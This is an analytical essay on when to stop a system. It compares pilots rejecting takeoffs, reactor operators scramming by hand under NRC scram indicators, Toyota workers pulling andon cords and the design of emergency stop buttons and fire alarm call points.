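Burst tyres show why the lists differ. A tyre failure at low speed is a good reason to stop, since the aircraft has plenty of runway left. At high speed, a burst tyre weakens the braking, so the aircraft needs more runway than the crew calculated, and the heat of a hard stop can burst other tyres. SKYbrary reports that Airbus advises crews to continue after a single tyre failure if they are within 20 knots of V1 and see no sign of other damage.

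Many aircraft help pilots keep to the stricter list by suppressing minor alerts. According to van Es, most modern aircraft hold back some system warnings from about 80 knots until the aircraft is 1,500 feet up. This spares the crew a distraction and makes them less likely to mistake a small fault for a serious one. A pilot who hears a warning at 120 knots can also assume that it matters. Suppressing alerts has an advantage over telling pilots to be less quick to react, because they don't have to learn to ignore anything. However, designers must decide in advance which alerts are minor, and a suppressed alert could occasionally have been the first sign of something worse.

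The hardest item to apply is "unsafe or unable to fly". Pilots can see an engine failure on their instruments and have a rule for it, but Van Es points out that they have few references for judging whether, say, severe vibration makes an aircraft unsafe. He describes a captain at Frankfurt who rejected a takeoff after a burst tyre caused a loud bang and violent shaking. The captain, who stopped on the runway, later said that he had never felt an aircraft vibrate so badly. The case shows that a pilot can reject a takeoff by mistake while sincerely believing that he is following the rule.

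### Before and after the 1993 training aid

Boeing led an industry effort to turn the early findings into a training package, released in 1993, that was meant to improve both decisions and stopping technique. The FAA recommended, in a circular printed with its *Takeoff Safety Training Aid* (1994), that airlines use simulators to practise engine failures, tyre failures, nuisance alerts and failures that threaten the takeoff, at both low and high speed.

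Van Es compared 1980–1993 with 1994–2008 to test whether matters had improved. He used 135 accidents and serious incidents from NLR's database in which the crew began to stop after V1. The sample covered commercial jets and turboprops worldwide weighing at least 5,500 kg. In 90% of cases, the aircraft didn't stop on the runway.

The rate of these events per takeoff fell by about 25%. The judgements of the crews' decisions changed less:

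| Was stopping the correct decision? | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| No | 51% | 44% |
| Yes | 33% | 32% |
| Unknown | 16% | 24% |

The fall from 51% to 44% may not mean that pilots' decisions improved. The unrounded percentages fit 63 events in the first period and 72 in the second, which would mean the study judged 32 decisions wrong in each period while the unknown cases rose from 10 to 17. Without the unknown cases, the share of wrong decisions went from 60% to 58%, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples this small.

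The same numbers make it less likely that better judgement caused the 25% fall. If training had mainly taught pilots when not to stop, accidents after wrong decisions should have fallen much more than accidents after correct ones. Per takeoff, accidents after wrong decisions fell by about a third and accidents after correct ones by a little over a quarter. A cause that reduced both, such as fewer equipment failures, would fit this pattern well. The unknown cases could still hide a real improvement in judgement.

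Van Es says that nobody can attribute the fall to training alone. Engines became more reliable, tyres and maintenance probably improved, and more aircraft suppressed minor alerts. It is also unclear how many pilots received the training. The large American airlines all adopted the training package within a few years, but others adopted only parts of it, and a very brief survey of European pilots suggested it was no longer well known. Comparing early adopters with other airlines would have been a better test than comparing two periods. Even then, accident records alone could not show whether pilots had become less likely to make unneeded stops that ended safely.

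Rejecting a takeoff is difficult partly because crews have little time to act. In Qantas's unannounced 1970 simulator test, 17% of pilots took more than four seconds to act after the first call that an engine had failed. A three-second delay can add 9 to 18 knots to the aircraft's speed. In 11% of the later accidents in van Es's sample, the crew decided before V1 to stop but began stopping after it. Judging the danger better would have helped those crews only if they had also judged it faster.

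What pilots practise also matters. Van Es found that 82% of the later stops were for reasons other than the engines, while simulator sessions often presented only engine failures. He recommended adding other faults without warning to routine sessions and timing the pilots' responses. These sessions would also record decisions to continue, which accident databases leave out.

### When stopping after V1 was right

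Roughly a third of the decisions to reject takeoff in van Es's sample were correct even though they came too late for a normal stop. According to SKYbrary, a pilot whose aircraft will not rotate may have to stop, even if the aircraft is certain to run off the end of the runway. Incorrect loading or a fault in the controls can prevent rotation.

That happened to a Boeing MD-83 at Ypsilanti, Michigan, on 8 March 2017, with 116 people on board. The NTSB's *Rejected takeoff and runway excursion at Willow Run Airport, Ypsilanti, Michigan* explains that the aircraft had been parked near a large hangar for two days in gusty wind. Turbulence from the hangar jammed the right elevator, one of the tail surfaces that raise the nose. The elevators on this type sit high on the tail, and the crew had no way to detect the jam during their checks.

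According to the NTSB's *Undetectable Flight Control Malfunction Cause of Jetliner Runway Excursion* (2019), the aircraft reached V1, about 137 knots, about 5,000 feet down a 7,500-foot runway. The nose stayed down when the captain pulled back on the controls, and he rejected the takeoff 12 seconds after V1. The aircraft left the runway at about 100 knots, crossed 950 feet of safety area, broke through a fence and stopped beyond a road. One passenger had a minor injury.

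The NTSB called the decision "timely and appropriate" and confirmed from the flight data that the aircraft had not responded to the controls. It also found that the captain could not have recognised the problem in time to stop on the runway. Following a strict rule against stopping after V1 would have made this accident much worse.

The other pilot, a check airman who was training the captain on the type, questioned the decision but followed company procedure and did not take over. The investigators concluded that "the results could have been catastrophic" if he had, as quoted in Flight Safety Australia's *At the sharp end*. The airport had improved the safety area beyond the runway, which made the needed stop less harmful but did not affect anyone's decision.

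In other cases, it is less clear whether the stop was needed. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 first officer who rejected a takeoff after V1 because he believed the aircraft was unsafe to fly. The aircraft stopped undamaged with 500 metres of runway left. The Dutch Safety Board neither faulted nor condoned his decision. His reason for stopping was an accepted one, but it doesn't show whether the aircraft could have flown.

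### Cases and figures since 2020

Pilots still reject takeoffs after V1 for reasons that their procedures do not allow. *Rejected Take Offs* (2025), a safety note from the Honourable Company of Air Pilots, a London-based professional body, describes a 737 captain at East Midlands in 2020 who took control and stopped above V1 because of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. His airline's procedures excluded windshear as a reason to stop, even below V1. At Gatwick in 2024, a 777 first officer responded to the V1 call by reducing thrust, briefly restored it, and then rejected the takeoff from 7 knots above V1. The note calls this inexplicable. The first officer's action looks more like a slip than a judgement about danger, so a stricter threshold would probably not have prevented it.

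The note also warns that crews sometimes continue takeoffs they should have rejected. At Amsterdam in 2019, a 737 crew began taking off from a taxiway at night and stopped only when air traffic control told them to. Neither pilot had noticed that the lights were different or that the taxiway was half as wide as the runway.

In other cases the crew get little warning. SKYbrary describes two 737 takeoffs in 2021, at Lisbon and Yerevan, in which the crews had made errors with the performance data. The Lisbon aircraft took off just before the end of the runway. At Yerevan, the crew realised they were short of runway when it was too late to stop, and the takeoff roll went 81 metres past the end. Both aircraft flew, so neither case contradicts the FAA's finding about aircraft unable to take off, but they show that a decision to continue may come close to disaster even when it turns out to be harmless.

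Newer data could improve the estimates of how often pilots reject takeoffs. In July 2024, CANSO (2024), an association of air traffic control organisations, added rejected takeoffs to a safety dashboard from the flight-tracking company Aireon. The dashboard counts any aircraft that exceeds 60 knots on a runway but does not take off, and gives the rate per 10,000 flights. CANSO's *New Safety Data Released for October* (2025) reports that the rate rose in South America in late 2024 and held steady or fell everywhere else.

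CANSO shares its rates of rejected takeoffs only with its members. Van Es's older figures imply a rate of about 2.4 per 10,000 flights when only stops at 60 knots or above are counted, which leaves out the 56% that pilots made at lower speeds. If CANSO published its rates, readers could check whether that estimate still holds. They still couldn't tell how many of the stops were needed, because the system records the aircraft's speed but not the crew's reason for stopping.

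## Operators shutting down nuclear reactors by hand

Reactor operators, like pilots, train to decide quickly whether to stop, but stopping a reactor is much safer than stopping a plane. When an operator shuts down a healthy reactor, the plant loses several days of output, but the shutdown rarely puts anyone at risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, also records the shutdown. The nuclear industry has warned since the 1980s that counting these shutdowns could make operators hesitate when they should act.

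### What a scram does

A scram, or reactor trip, is the sudden shutdown of a reactor, usually by pushing control rods into the core to absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. The NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* uses the word for both automatic and manual shutdowns. In an automatic scram, the reactor protection system shuts down the reactor when a reading such as pressure or water level passes a set limit. In a manual scram, an operator in the control room does so with a switch. The fuel keeps giving off heat afterwards, so the staff still have to cool it.

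Operators often scram a reactor before it reaches the automatic limit because the plant is plainly heading for it. Suppose the pumps that supply the reactor with water fail and nobody can restart them. The water level will soon reach the limit and the reactor will stop anyway, so scramming early might lose a minute of output, but it leaves more water in the reactor and doesn't depend on the protection system working. The best stop threshold in this case is therefore very low.

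Operators make many of these decisions by following procedures set in advance. The NRC's *Changes to the Unplanned Scram and Unplanned Scram with Loss of Normal* (2000) lists shutdowns made under emergency, abnormal operating and alarm response procedures among its examples of unplanned shutdowns.

The decision to scram is harder when a fault might clear up. A pump may recover, or the operators may be able to keep the reactor running at reduced power, in which case a scram stops generation unnecessarily. Over the last five years, reactors took an average of about 11 days to return to 95% power after a scram, according to NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally of NRC reports. Some of that time was presumably spent repairing whatever failed, so recovery should be faster when there was no fault.

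### How often operators scram

NRC staff have tracked scrams since 2011 by reading the event reports that plants must file. NukeWorker counts 779 scrams in those reports, of which 464 were automatic and 315, or about 40%, were manual. Its figure for 2026 looks unreliable because, in early October, the latest entry in its log was dated November. A few wrong entries would barely change the manual share.

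The 779 scrams happened at 103 reactors, so operators scrammed each reactor by hand about once every five years. At a plant with six shifts of operators, each shift would do this about once every 30 years, which is as rare as a rejected takeoff for a long-haul pilot.

Scrams used to be far more common. The 1980s figures below come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own standards body. *Response to INPO Letter Regarding the Use of Performance Indicators* (Taylor, 1989) forwarded INPO's letters to the NRC's commissioners. The 2000 figure comes from NRC (2002), and the later ones come from NukeWorker. The last three rates are based on an assumed fleet of 100 reactors.

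| Period | What was counted | Scrams per reactor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–82 | Automatic scrams | 5.5 |
| 1988 (projected) | Automatic scrams | 2.3 |
| 2000 | All scrams (92) | About 0.9 |
| 2013, the highest year since 2011 | All scrams (69) | About 0.7 |
| Average of the last five full years | All scrams (41 a year) | About 0.4 |

The NRC's own analysis shows a similar fall. The yearly average since 2020 is roughly half that of 2000–2004, despite a slight recent rise (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*).

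None of these sources classifies manual scrams as needed or unneeded, so the share of the 315 manual scrams that were needed is unknown. When NRC staff decide whether to include an event, they consider whether the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction), whether the shutdown was planned, and whether it was a response to a degraded condition in the plant. INPO's letters often mention "unnecessary scrams" but don't give a count of them.

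The share of manual scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) that were needed is probably much higher than the share of emergency brake pulls that were needed on the New York subway, because most of these scrams seem to have followed a real fault. Nobody has recorded how often the plant would have recovered without a scram. Rerunning events without the scram on a plant's training simulator could give an estimate for some of them.

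### How counting scrams could suppress needed ones

INPO objected to the NRC's use of scram counts because a count treats needed and unneeded scrams alike, so a plant looks better with fewer of either. Managers can lower the count by fixing the equipment that causes scrams, which makes the plant safer. But operators under pressure to lower the count may also start waiting for stronger evidence before they shut down the reactor, and the NRC would then see an improving figure at a plant that was becoming more dangerous.

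In July 1984, INPO complained that an NRC official had reported a rise in the average number of scrams per plant, from 5.5 in 1980–82 to 6.5 in 1983, when INPO's own study showed a fall. INPO concluded that the official's 1983 figure must have included manual trips and start-up tests, while the 1980–82 average covered only automatic scrams.

A year later, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the NRC that "we cannot afford to have any operator feel concern over initiating a scram". He repeated the warning to the NRC's chairman in November 1986, two days before the commissioners approved a set of performance indicators that included scrams. In August 1988 another INPO executive asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out of a report on scram reduction.

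In his longest letter, of September 1989, Pate reported that INPO had reviewed 61 recent NRC assessments of plants and found that 37 mentioned automatic scrams or their rate, often praising a fall or calling for further reductions. He also wrote that in several events since early 1988, operators had been slow to scram by hand when conditions called for a rapid shutdown. He acknowledged that he could not directly attribute these delays to pressure from the NRC. Nobody can tell whether the NRC's counting of scrams made any difference without knowing how often operators were slow before it began.

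His best example was maintenance at one plant, where staff became reluctant to file new repair orders after the NRC's regional office pressed for a smaller backlog. INPO's inspectors then found that an exceptionally large share of the defects they spotted were missing from the repair system. If this account is right, pressure to lower a count led staff to report fewer defects. But failing to file a form is a much smaller step than failing to shut down a reactor in trouble, so the case doesn't show that similar pressure would stop operators from doing that.

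INPO was an interested party that wanted plant managers, not the regulator, to control how performance figures were used. It encouraged utilities to set their own targets for automatic scrams. It did at least avoid publishing counts of manual scrams. Counting only automatic scrams gives operators a reason to act early, because a manual scram made just before the limit that triggers an automatic one is left out.

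Taylor, then acting head of the NRC's staff, told the commissioners that the staff generally disagreed with INPO. He wrote that its examples did not indicate widespread misuse, but that the staff would issue clearer guidance because people could misinterpret the figures.

### The commissioners' doubts in 2000

The NRC made the count more formal in April 2000, when it began a new system of inspections and performance indicators called the Reactor Oversight Process. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) gives the formula for the scram indicator, which includes manual scrams:

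unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ hours critical in those quarters × 7,000

Seven thousand hours is about a year of operation at 80% of capacity. A plant is in the green band if it has up to 3 scrams per 7,000 hours. Above 3 it is in the white band, where the NRC may increase its oversight. The yellow band starts above 6 and the red band above 25. A reactor that ran for 8,000 hours with three scrams would score 2.6 and stay green, but a fourth scram would raise its score to 3.5 and put it in the white band.

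The NRC based the two higher limits on computer models of a sample of plants. Six scrams a year corresponded to an increase of 1 in 100,000 in the yearly chance of core damage, and 25 to an increase of 1 in 10,000. These figures imply that each extra scram adds a few in a million to the chance of core damage. On safety grounds alone, then, an operator should scram on very slight evidence of serious danger. The main loss from an unneeded scram is the electricity the plant would have generated.

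On 13 March 2000, weeks before the new system began, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, asked the NRC to stop counting manual scrams. According to the NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000), NRC chairman Richard Meserve pointed out that NEI had not raised the matter at a public meeting a few days earlier, and that the companies seemed to disagree about whether it mattered in practice. He was reluctant to change the indicator just before its introduction because the NRC had set the limits with manual scrams included.

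A year earlier, Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield had asked representatives of the NRC's staff, NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, about manual scrams. They had all agreed that manual and automatic scrams were equivalent in risk. None of them had mentioned a danger of discouraging operators from scramming manually, and neither had the many plant managers he had asked since. The managers' silence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a manager has an obvious reason not to tell a commissioner that the plant's operators might put a statistic before safety.

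Commissioner Nils Diaz was more sympathetic. He wanted the staff to take care that counting manual scrams did not in itself restrict operators' safety actions, and to focus on what had caused the operator to act. He also wanted the NRC to tell companies that safety was their responsibility, "PIs or no PIs" (performance indicators), and that it would take into account any failure to act. All five commissioners supported counting manual scrams at first and reviewing the question later.

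The indicator's design limits the incentive to hold back from a manual scram in two ways. First, manual and automatic scrams count equally, so an operator who expects an automatic scram gains nothing by waiting for it. Waiting improves the figure only if the plant might recover without any scram. Second, most plants are far from the limit. If scrams occurred at random at the recent rate of 0.4 per reactor a year, roughly one reactor in 100 would have three or more in any year, so that another might turn the indicator white. At the rate in 2000, the figure would have been about six in 100. However, the reactors near the limit may well be the ones with the most faults, where hesitation would be most dangerous.

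### A pilot that compared two ways of counting

The industry proposed counting "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead of scrams. The NRC defined these as unplanned shutdowns, by control rods, boron or other means, that took the reactor from critical to shut down within 15 minutes. A manual scram would normally still count, so an operator who worried about the old indicator would probably not have worried less about this one. Operators might also have chosen to shut down slowly, since a shutdown that took 20 minutes would not count.

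Volunteer plants with 21 reactors reported both measures for six months starting in October 2000, and NRC staff found the same eight scrams under each. The staff then checked the 92 scrams reported across the industry in 2000 and judged that the replacement would probably have missed 13 of them, or 14%. A simple change to the guidance would have captured six of the 13, but a working group of NRC and industry staff could not find simple and effective wording to capture the other seven.

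In March 2002 the NRC announced that it would keep the old indicator. It concluded that the replacement would probably miss some scrams and increase the risk of unintended consequences, would be harder to report accurately, and did not resolve the concern about operators holding back from manual shutdowns.

The result was a good reason to reject the replacement, but it did not show whether counting manual scrams makes operators hesitate. The pilot compared two reports of the same events, and an event in which an operator should have scrammed but didn't could be missing from both. The NRC also kept judging the volunteer plants by the old indicator, so their operators had the same incentives as before. Even if the NRC had stopped counting manual scrams at these plants, eight scrams in six months would have been far too few to show a change in behaviour.

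A better test would measure how long operators wait before they scram the reactor. Plant recordings could show when conditions first met a procedure's criteria for a scram and when the operator acted. Investigators could then compare delays at plants near the white band with delays elsewhere. They could also look at automatic scrams where operators had time to scram by hand first, and at faults where the reactor kept running although the procedure called for a scram.

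Long-term trends make it unlikely that operators suppressed many needed scrams to improve the figures, though this evidence is indirect. King reports that yearly accident precursors, meaning events or equipment failures that bring a reactor measurably closer to core damage, fell by about 60% over 25 years, while scrams roughly halved. If suppression had been widespread, precursors should have risen, or at least fallen more slowly than scrams. The trends don't rule out occasional hesitation, and the two measures overlap because a scram can be part of a precursor.

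### The indicators in 2026

A second indicator counted scrams in which the plant lost its normal means of removing heat. The NRC tested a replacement for it in the pilot but also kept this original indicator, with a clearer definition. Companies continued to dispute which scrams counted. In 2007 the NRC replaced the indicator with one for unplanned scrams with complications, such as problems with control rods, emergency power or the water supply. Under NRC guidance, the new indicator includes both manual and automatic scrams, and a plant leaves the green band if it has more than one such scram in four quarters.

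In April 2026, NEI asked the NRC to abolish this indicator. Writing for NEI in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) argued that the indicator duplicates other oversight and is hard to interpret, as it has prompted four of the eight requests for clarification on all indicators since 2022. The paper mentions the old worry about operators only as history. It also argues that the main indicator already counts every unplanned scram, including manual ones, although in 2000 NEI had asked the NRC to leave manual scrams out.

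Abolishing the indicator would remove one consequence of a complicated manual scram, but the scram would still count in the main indicator. Riti also notes that every unplanned scram leads to an NRC follow-up inspection, so a plant would have some regulatory reason to avoid scrams even without either indicator.

The NRC acknowledged receiving the proposal at a meeting on 23 April. *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Bi-Monthly Public Meeting* (Benney, 2026), issued on 13 May, recorded no decision. By then, the NRC had dropped a plan to revise all its indicators together and was reviewing them case by case.

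King's paper cited the fall in scrams, along with other trends, as grounds for cutting routine inspections. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the commissioners voted on 25 March 2026 for changes that, with other measures, reduce the hours spent on those inspections by 38%. Inspectors in the control room are among the few people who might notice an operator hesitating to scram, so the NRC now has more reason to find out whether counting scrams makes operators hesitate.

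## Workers stopping the assembly line

A worker on a Toyota assembly line may signal for a stop several times in one shift, whereas operators scram each American reactor by hand about once every five years. The worker pulls the andon cord, a rope above the line, to light a lamp. Toyota can accept so many signals because a pull first calls for help and stops the line only if the problem remains.

### What happens after a pull

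Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case on Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A. describes the company's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, in May 1992. The assembly line then had 353 workstations, and a worker had 57 seconds to complete a set of tasks on each car. CIMM, a Brazilian industry website, hosts a student's summary of the case.

Lines on the floor show workers whether they are keeping up. Work on a car starts at a green line and should be 70% done at a yellow line and finished at a red one. A worker who is behind at the yellow line, or who notices any other problem, pulls the cord. A light flashes, loud music plays, a signboard shows the station's number, and the team leader runs over. If the leader can solve the problem at once, a second pull turns off the light and music, and the assembly line keeps moving. Otherwise the assembly line stops when the car reaches the red line,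 and the group leader, the next supervisor up, comes over.

Toyota calls this a fixed-position stop. A worker who pulls the cord at the yellow line gives the leader about 17 seconds to respond before the line stops. In Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory*, the consultant Mark Graban cites a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier that puts the usual window at 5 to 30 seconds.

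The delay also lets workers at the other stations finish a task before the line stops. Stopping them halfway through could cause new mistakes. In the layout Liker and Meier describe, only one segment of the line stops, and a small stock of cars between segments keeps the others supplied for a few minutes, but Toyota UK says the entire line pauses at its Burnaston plant. Restarting takes time either way, because the stations have to get back in step.

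The cord is therefore a graded stop, designed mainly for defects and delays. A worker whose hand is caught in a machine needs a control that stops it immediately.

### Someone has to come

The system works only if a team leader is free to answer. At Georgetown in 1992, a team usually had four members and a leader. Graban visited Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan in 2012 and reported on Lean Blog that it had one leader for every eight workers on average.

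According to the Georgetown case, each worker pulled the cord about 12 times a shift. A leader with four workers would therefore have had 48 calls in 450 minutes of working time, or about one every nine minutes, and a leader with eight workers would have had about one every five minutes. Leaders also filled in for workers who had to leave the line, and could not easily answer other calls while they did.

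Some plants have team leads who aren't free to help workers. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* quotes an anonymous 2019 review by an employee of Hino, a truck maker in the Toyota group, who wrote that team leads at a West Virginia plant were normally covering a workstation themselves. One review can't establish how the plant ran, but the system can clearly fail if team leads are too busy to help. Liker and Meier advise companies not to let workers stop the line until the company has the staff to respond.

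### How often workers pull the cord

Three figures for Georgetown are in circulation, and they differ by a factor of more than 20.

The lowest figure is also the best known. In *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report from the plant, Schifferes (2007) wrote that workers there pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice a week. He did not give a source for either number.

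Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* gives a figure of 5,000 pulls a day at Toyota's Georgetown plant. Miller took this figure from the plant's own virtual tour, so it comes from Toyota, although a public tour is not a production record. Miller adds that the plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day, or 2.5 pulls per vehicle.

The third figure, from the Georgetown case, is a dozen pulls per worker per shift. The plant had 769 team members in assembly and parts handling, apparently across both shifts, so they would have made about 9,200 pulls a day. Counting only one worker per shift at each of the 353 stations gives nearly 8,500.

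| Plant | Date | Figure as reported | Equivalent per five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown, Harvard case | 1992 | About 12 per worker per shift | About 46,000 |
| Georgetown, virtual tour | Not given | 5,000 a day | 25,000 |
| Georgetown, BBC | 2007 | 2,000 a week | 2,000 |
| Ford Dearborn, BBC | 2007 | 2 a week | 2 |

The 1992 figure may be high because the plant was less than four years old, had recently switched to a new model and was having problems with defective seats. The other figures may cover different parts of the plant. But the gap between 25,000 and 2,000 is probably too large to explain this way, since both figures are supposed to describe a mature factory.

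The two figures may count different events. According to the Harvard case, about one pull in 12 typically stopped the line. At that ratio, 25,000 pulls a week would cause about 2,100 stops, close to the BBC's 2,000. Schifferes also treated a pull as a stop, describing a worker who "pulls a cord, stopping the production line" over a badly fitting seatbelt. He may have received a count of stops and reported it as a count of pulls. This is a guess, and it applies a 1992 ratio to later figures, but it would reconcile the two numbers.

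### One stop for every 12 pulls

If each of roughly 385 workers on a shift caused one stop, some part of the line would have stopped about every 70 seconds. That is frequent enough to treat the ratio with caution, but it is possible because the line had several segments and a stop could be very short. According to the case, lost production had forced the plant to work overtime that week.

Observations at other Toyota plants at least support the view that stops are much rarer than pulls. At Takaoka, Graban saw workers pulling the cords almost constantly but the line stopping only once. At Toyota's Kyushu plant, a visitor from Gemba Academy, a training company, saw signboards with a goal of 97% of planned output and one line running at 98%. Stops can't have reduced output much there, unless the plan already allowed for them.

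The ratio doesn't show what share of pulls were needed. When a leader cancels a pull, the worker may have spotted a real defect that the leader then fixed, or may have needed help to catch up. In other cases the leader checks and finds nothing wrong. Only these cases resemble false alarms, and none of these accounts gives a figure for them. Some pulls that did stop the line may also have been for trivial problems that the leader reached too late.

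Rockwell Automation's *Andon Solution Delivers Better Decision Making at Toyota* describes a system that lets Toyota's British company analyse its past andon records. If leaders also noted what they found at each station, the company could work out how many of the pulls were needed.

### Why Toyota tolerates so many pulls

A pull that doesn't stop the line costs little. Georgetown's assembly workers earned an average of $17 an hour in 1992 and their leaders slightly more, so a minute of a leader's time cost about 30 cents. Idling all 385 workers on a shift for a minute would have cost about $110 in wages alone.

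Suppose that catching a defect at the station saves $30 in later repairs. If a pull costs 30 cents, it is worth making whenever the chance of a defect is above 1%. If every pull stopped the whole line for a minute, it would cost more than the $30 saved, so pulling would not be worthwhile even if the worker was certain of the defect. A low threshold for pulling makes sense because the leader arrives quickly enough to keep many pulls from stopping the line.

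This leaves out the cost of employing leaders to respond. A company with one leader for every four workers has paid for much of the response before anyone pulls the cord. The leaders do other useful work, including improving the process so that problems don't recur, but a plant with few defects might not recover the expense.

Missed defects can cost far more than the $30 in the example. In July 2024, Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American-built vehicles needed repairs after assembly. When the backlog gets bad enough, he said, the company has to stop the main plant to clear it.

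Workers also have a personal reason not to stop the line. In Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), Graban points out that pulling the cord lights up the worker's station number and brings a supervisor, while an ignored defect becomes someone else's problem later. He argues that workers will keep pulling it only if the supervisor reacts well even when they are wrong twice in a row. This is a consultant's opinion rather than a measured result, but it fits the incentives. Japanese workers may not find this any easier. Graban's guide at Takaoka, who had lived in Japan for 21 years, told him that speaking up about problems does not come naturally there.

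Toyota doesn't stop the line for every defect, either. In 1992, its Georgetown plant let cars with defective or missing seats pile up for later repair, partly because solving the problem on the line might have meant more stops. The guide at Takaoka similarly distinguished a faulty steering wheel, which workers can replace at the end of the line, from a faulty wiring harness deep inside the car, which they can't.

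### Did fear keep Ford's count low?

Schifferes blamed Ford's two pulls a week on "generations of mistrust" between workers and managers. Many writers on manufacturing have repeated the comparison as a lesson about fear. Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), which Graban has since updated, argues that Ford's workers had learned to fear the consequences of pulling the cord.

The comparison is weak. One plant was new and built trucks, while the other had been building cars since 1988. Schifferes did not report the workforce or output at Dearborn, so an activation rate cannot be calculated from his report. He also did not explain what Ford counted as a pull.

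Even so, these differences can't account for a thousandfold gap. If the Toyota figure counted pulls and the Ford figure counted only stops, Ford's two stops would correspond to 24 pulls at Toyota's ratio of pulls to stops, about an eightieth of Toyota's 2,000. If the Toyota figure counted stops, the gap would be wider. A new plant would also normally have more problems than an old one. If the figure of two is roughly right, Ford's workers almost certainly let many defects pass that Toyota's workers would have reported.

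Why they did so is much less clear. Liker told Graban that Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had created team leaders to answer the cord. Ford's finance department then said it would compare Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, which built the same trucks without these leaders, and would eliminate the role unless it proved worthwhile. Liker thought the BBC's explanation was accurate but incomplete. He believed the approach would have worked with more time, but admitted he couldn't prove it.

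Graban says Ford later dropped the role, but he doesn't say whether this happened before the BBC's count. If it did, pulling the cord would have either brought nobody or stopped the line completely. Even workers who fully trusted their managers might then have left the cord alone, because pulling it was disruptive and rarely helped. Graban now thinks people often stay quiet because they spoke up before and nothing happened.

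The workers may also have left the cord alone because their managers wanted the line kept running, rather than out of fear. A former Ford coach told Graban that the attitude at his plant, which had won a prize for its manufacturing methods, was to keep the line running and fix defects in the repair bays.

In Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Graban writes that nearly all of his sources among Ford's manufacturing specialists left between 2003 and 2008, and that he no longer knows whether the problem was ever as bad or as simple as the BBC suggested. He also notes that his sources' accounts suit the thesis of the book he is writing.

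The right remedy depends on the explanation. Promising not to blame anyone would help frightened workers, but not workers whose calls go unanswered. A target for pulls might only increase the number of pulls, just as a target for scrams might only reduce the number of scrams. Interviews would help to tell the explanations apart. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) used taped interviews with managers, workers and union officials to study NUMMI, a plant that Toyota and General Motors ran together. A researcher could have done the same at Dearborn.

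Missed stops are also easier to measure in factories than on railways, because the defect stays in the car. When an inspector finds a loose seatbelt at the end of the line, the company can identify the station that fitted it and check whether anyone there pulled the cord. Not every such defect is a missed stop, since the worker may have had no way to notice it. But Ford could have compared these records from before and after it removed the team leaders to see whether workers began to let more defects through.

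### Buttons instead of cords

Toyota began replacing the cords with buttons in the 2010s. The Lean Thinker's *Oh No! Toyota is "Cutting the andon cord!"* (2014) quotes an Automotive News report that a Toyota subsidiary first used them at a plant in Miyagi, and that Toyota's Tsutsumi plant switched in 2013. The new buttons are yellow and waist-high. *Toyota Cutting the Fabled Andon Cord, Symbol of Toyota Way* (2014), on Michel Baudin's blog, says that Toyota wanted to clear the space above the line and that a button shows more exactly where the problem is. Wireless buttons are also easier to move when Toyota rearranges a line.

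The 1992 booklet already said that a worker could pull a rope or push a button, and the same steps follow either way. Some commentators still saw the switch from ropes to buttons as the end of a tradition.

Replacing overhead cords with waist-high buttons could still affect how often workers call for help. The buttons are easier to reach, which might encourage workers to report small problems, but they are also easier to bump into. Toyota converted its plants at different times, so it could have compared calls per vehicle at plants with cords and plants with buttons. The 2014 reports do not include those figures.

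## Emergency stop buttons and alarm call points in plants and buildings

Emergency buttons that are easy to reach are also easy to press by accident. Toyota accepted that risk when it replaced its overhead cords with waist-high buttons, and an accidental call on its line usually takes half a minute of a team leader's time. In most factories and buildings, the button stops the machine or empties the building at once, so designers have more reason to prevent accidental presses.

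### What the machinery standard requires

ISO 13850, the international machinery standard, requires the emergency stop to work at all times and take priority, so a worker never has to work out which mode the machine is in before pressing the button. One deliberate action has to be enough to trigger the stop. Requiring the worker to unlock a panel or confirm the command would prevent many accidental stops, but it would be too slow for someone whose sleeve is caught in a roller.

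After an emergency stop, someone has to reset the button by hand and then give a separate command to restart the machine. This protects a worker who is still inside the machine when a colleague decides that the stop was a mistake. Manual reset prolongs every unneeded stop, but the person who goes to the button may find out why it was pressed.

### Collars, covers and keys

Designers can make accidental presses rarer in several ways, and some of them slow a real emergency response much more than others.

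| Measure | What it prevents | What it costs in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Side guard | Knocks from trolleys and carts | Almost nothing, since people press from the front |
| Raised collar | Brushes from a hip or elbow | The person has to aim, which is harder in thick gloves |
| Hinged cover | Most knocks, and some presses by people who want a different button | A second action |
| Key | Most misuse | Only people with a key can use the control |

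The best evidence on these measures comes from fire alarm call points, the red boxes on walls that people press or break to raise the alarm. In *Live investigations of false fire alarms*, Chagger (2015) reports that trolleys set off some call points by hitting them from the side. The European product standard tests call points with a hammer blow of 1.9 joules, but a 50 kg trolley at a slow walking pace has about 25 joules of kinetic energy. Chagger recommends fitting side guards where trolleys hit call points, rather than making all call points tougher.

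A cover has to be lifted before someone can press the button. The added delay is reasonable on a fire alarm, because a second or two rarely matters in a fire that someone has just noticed. It is much harder to justify on a machine that can crush a hand in less time.

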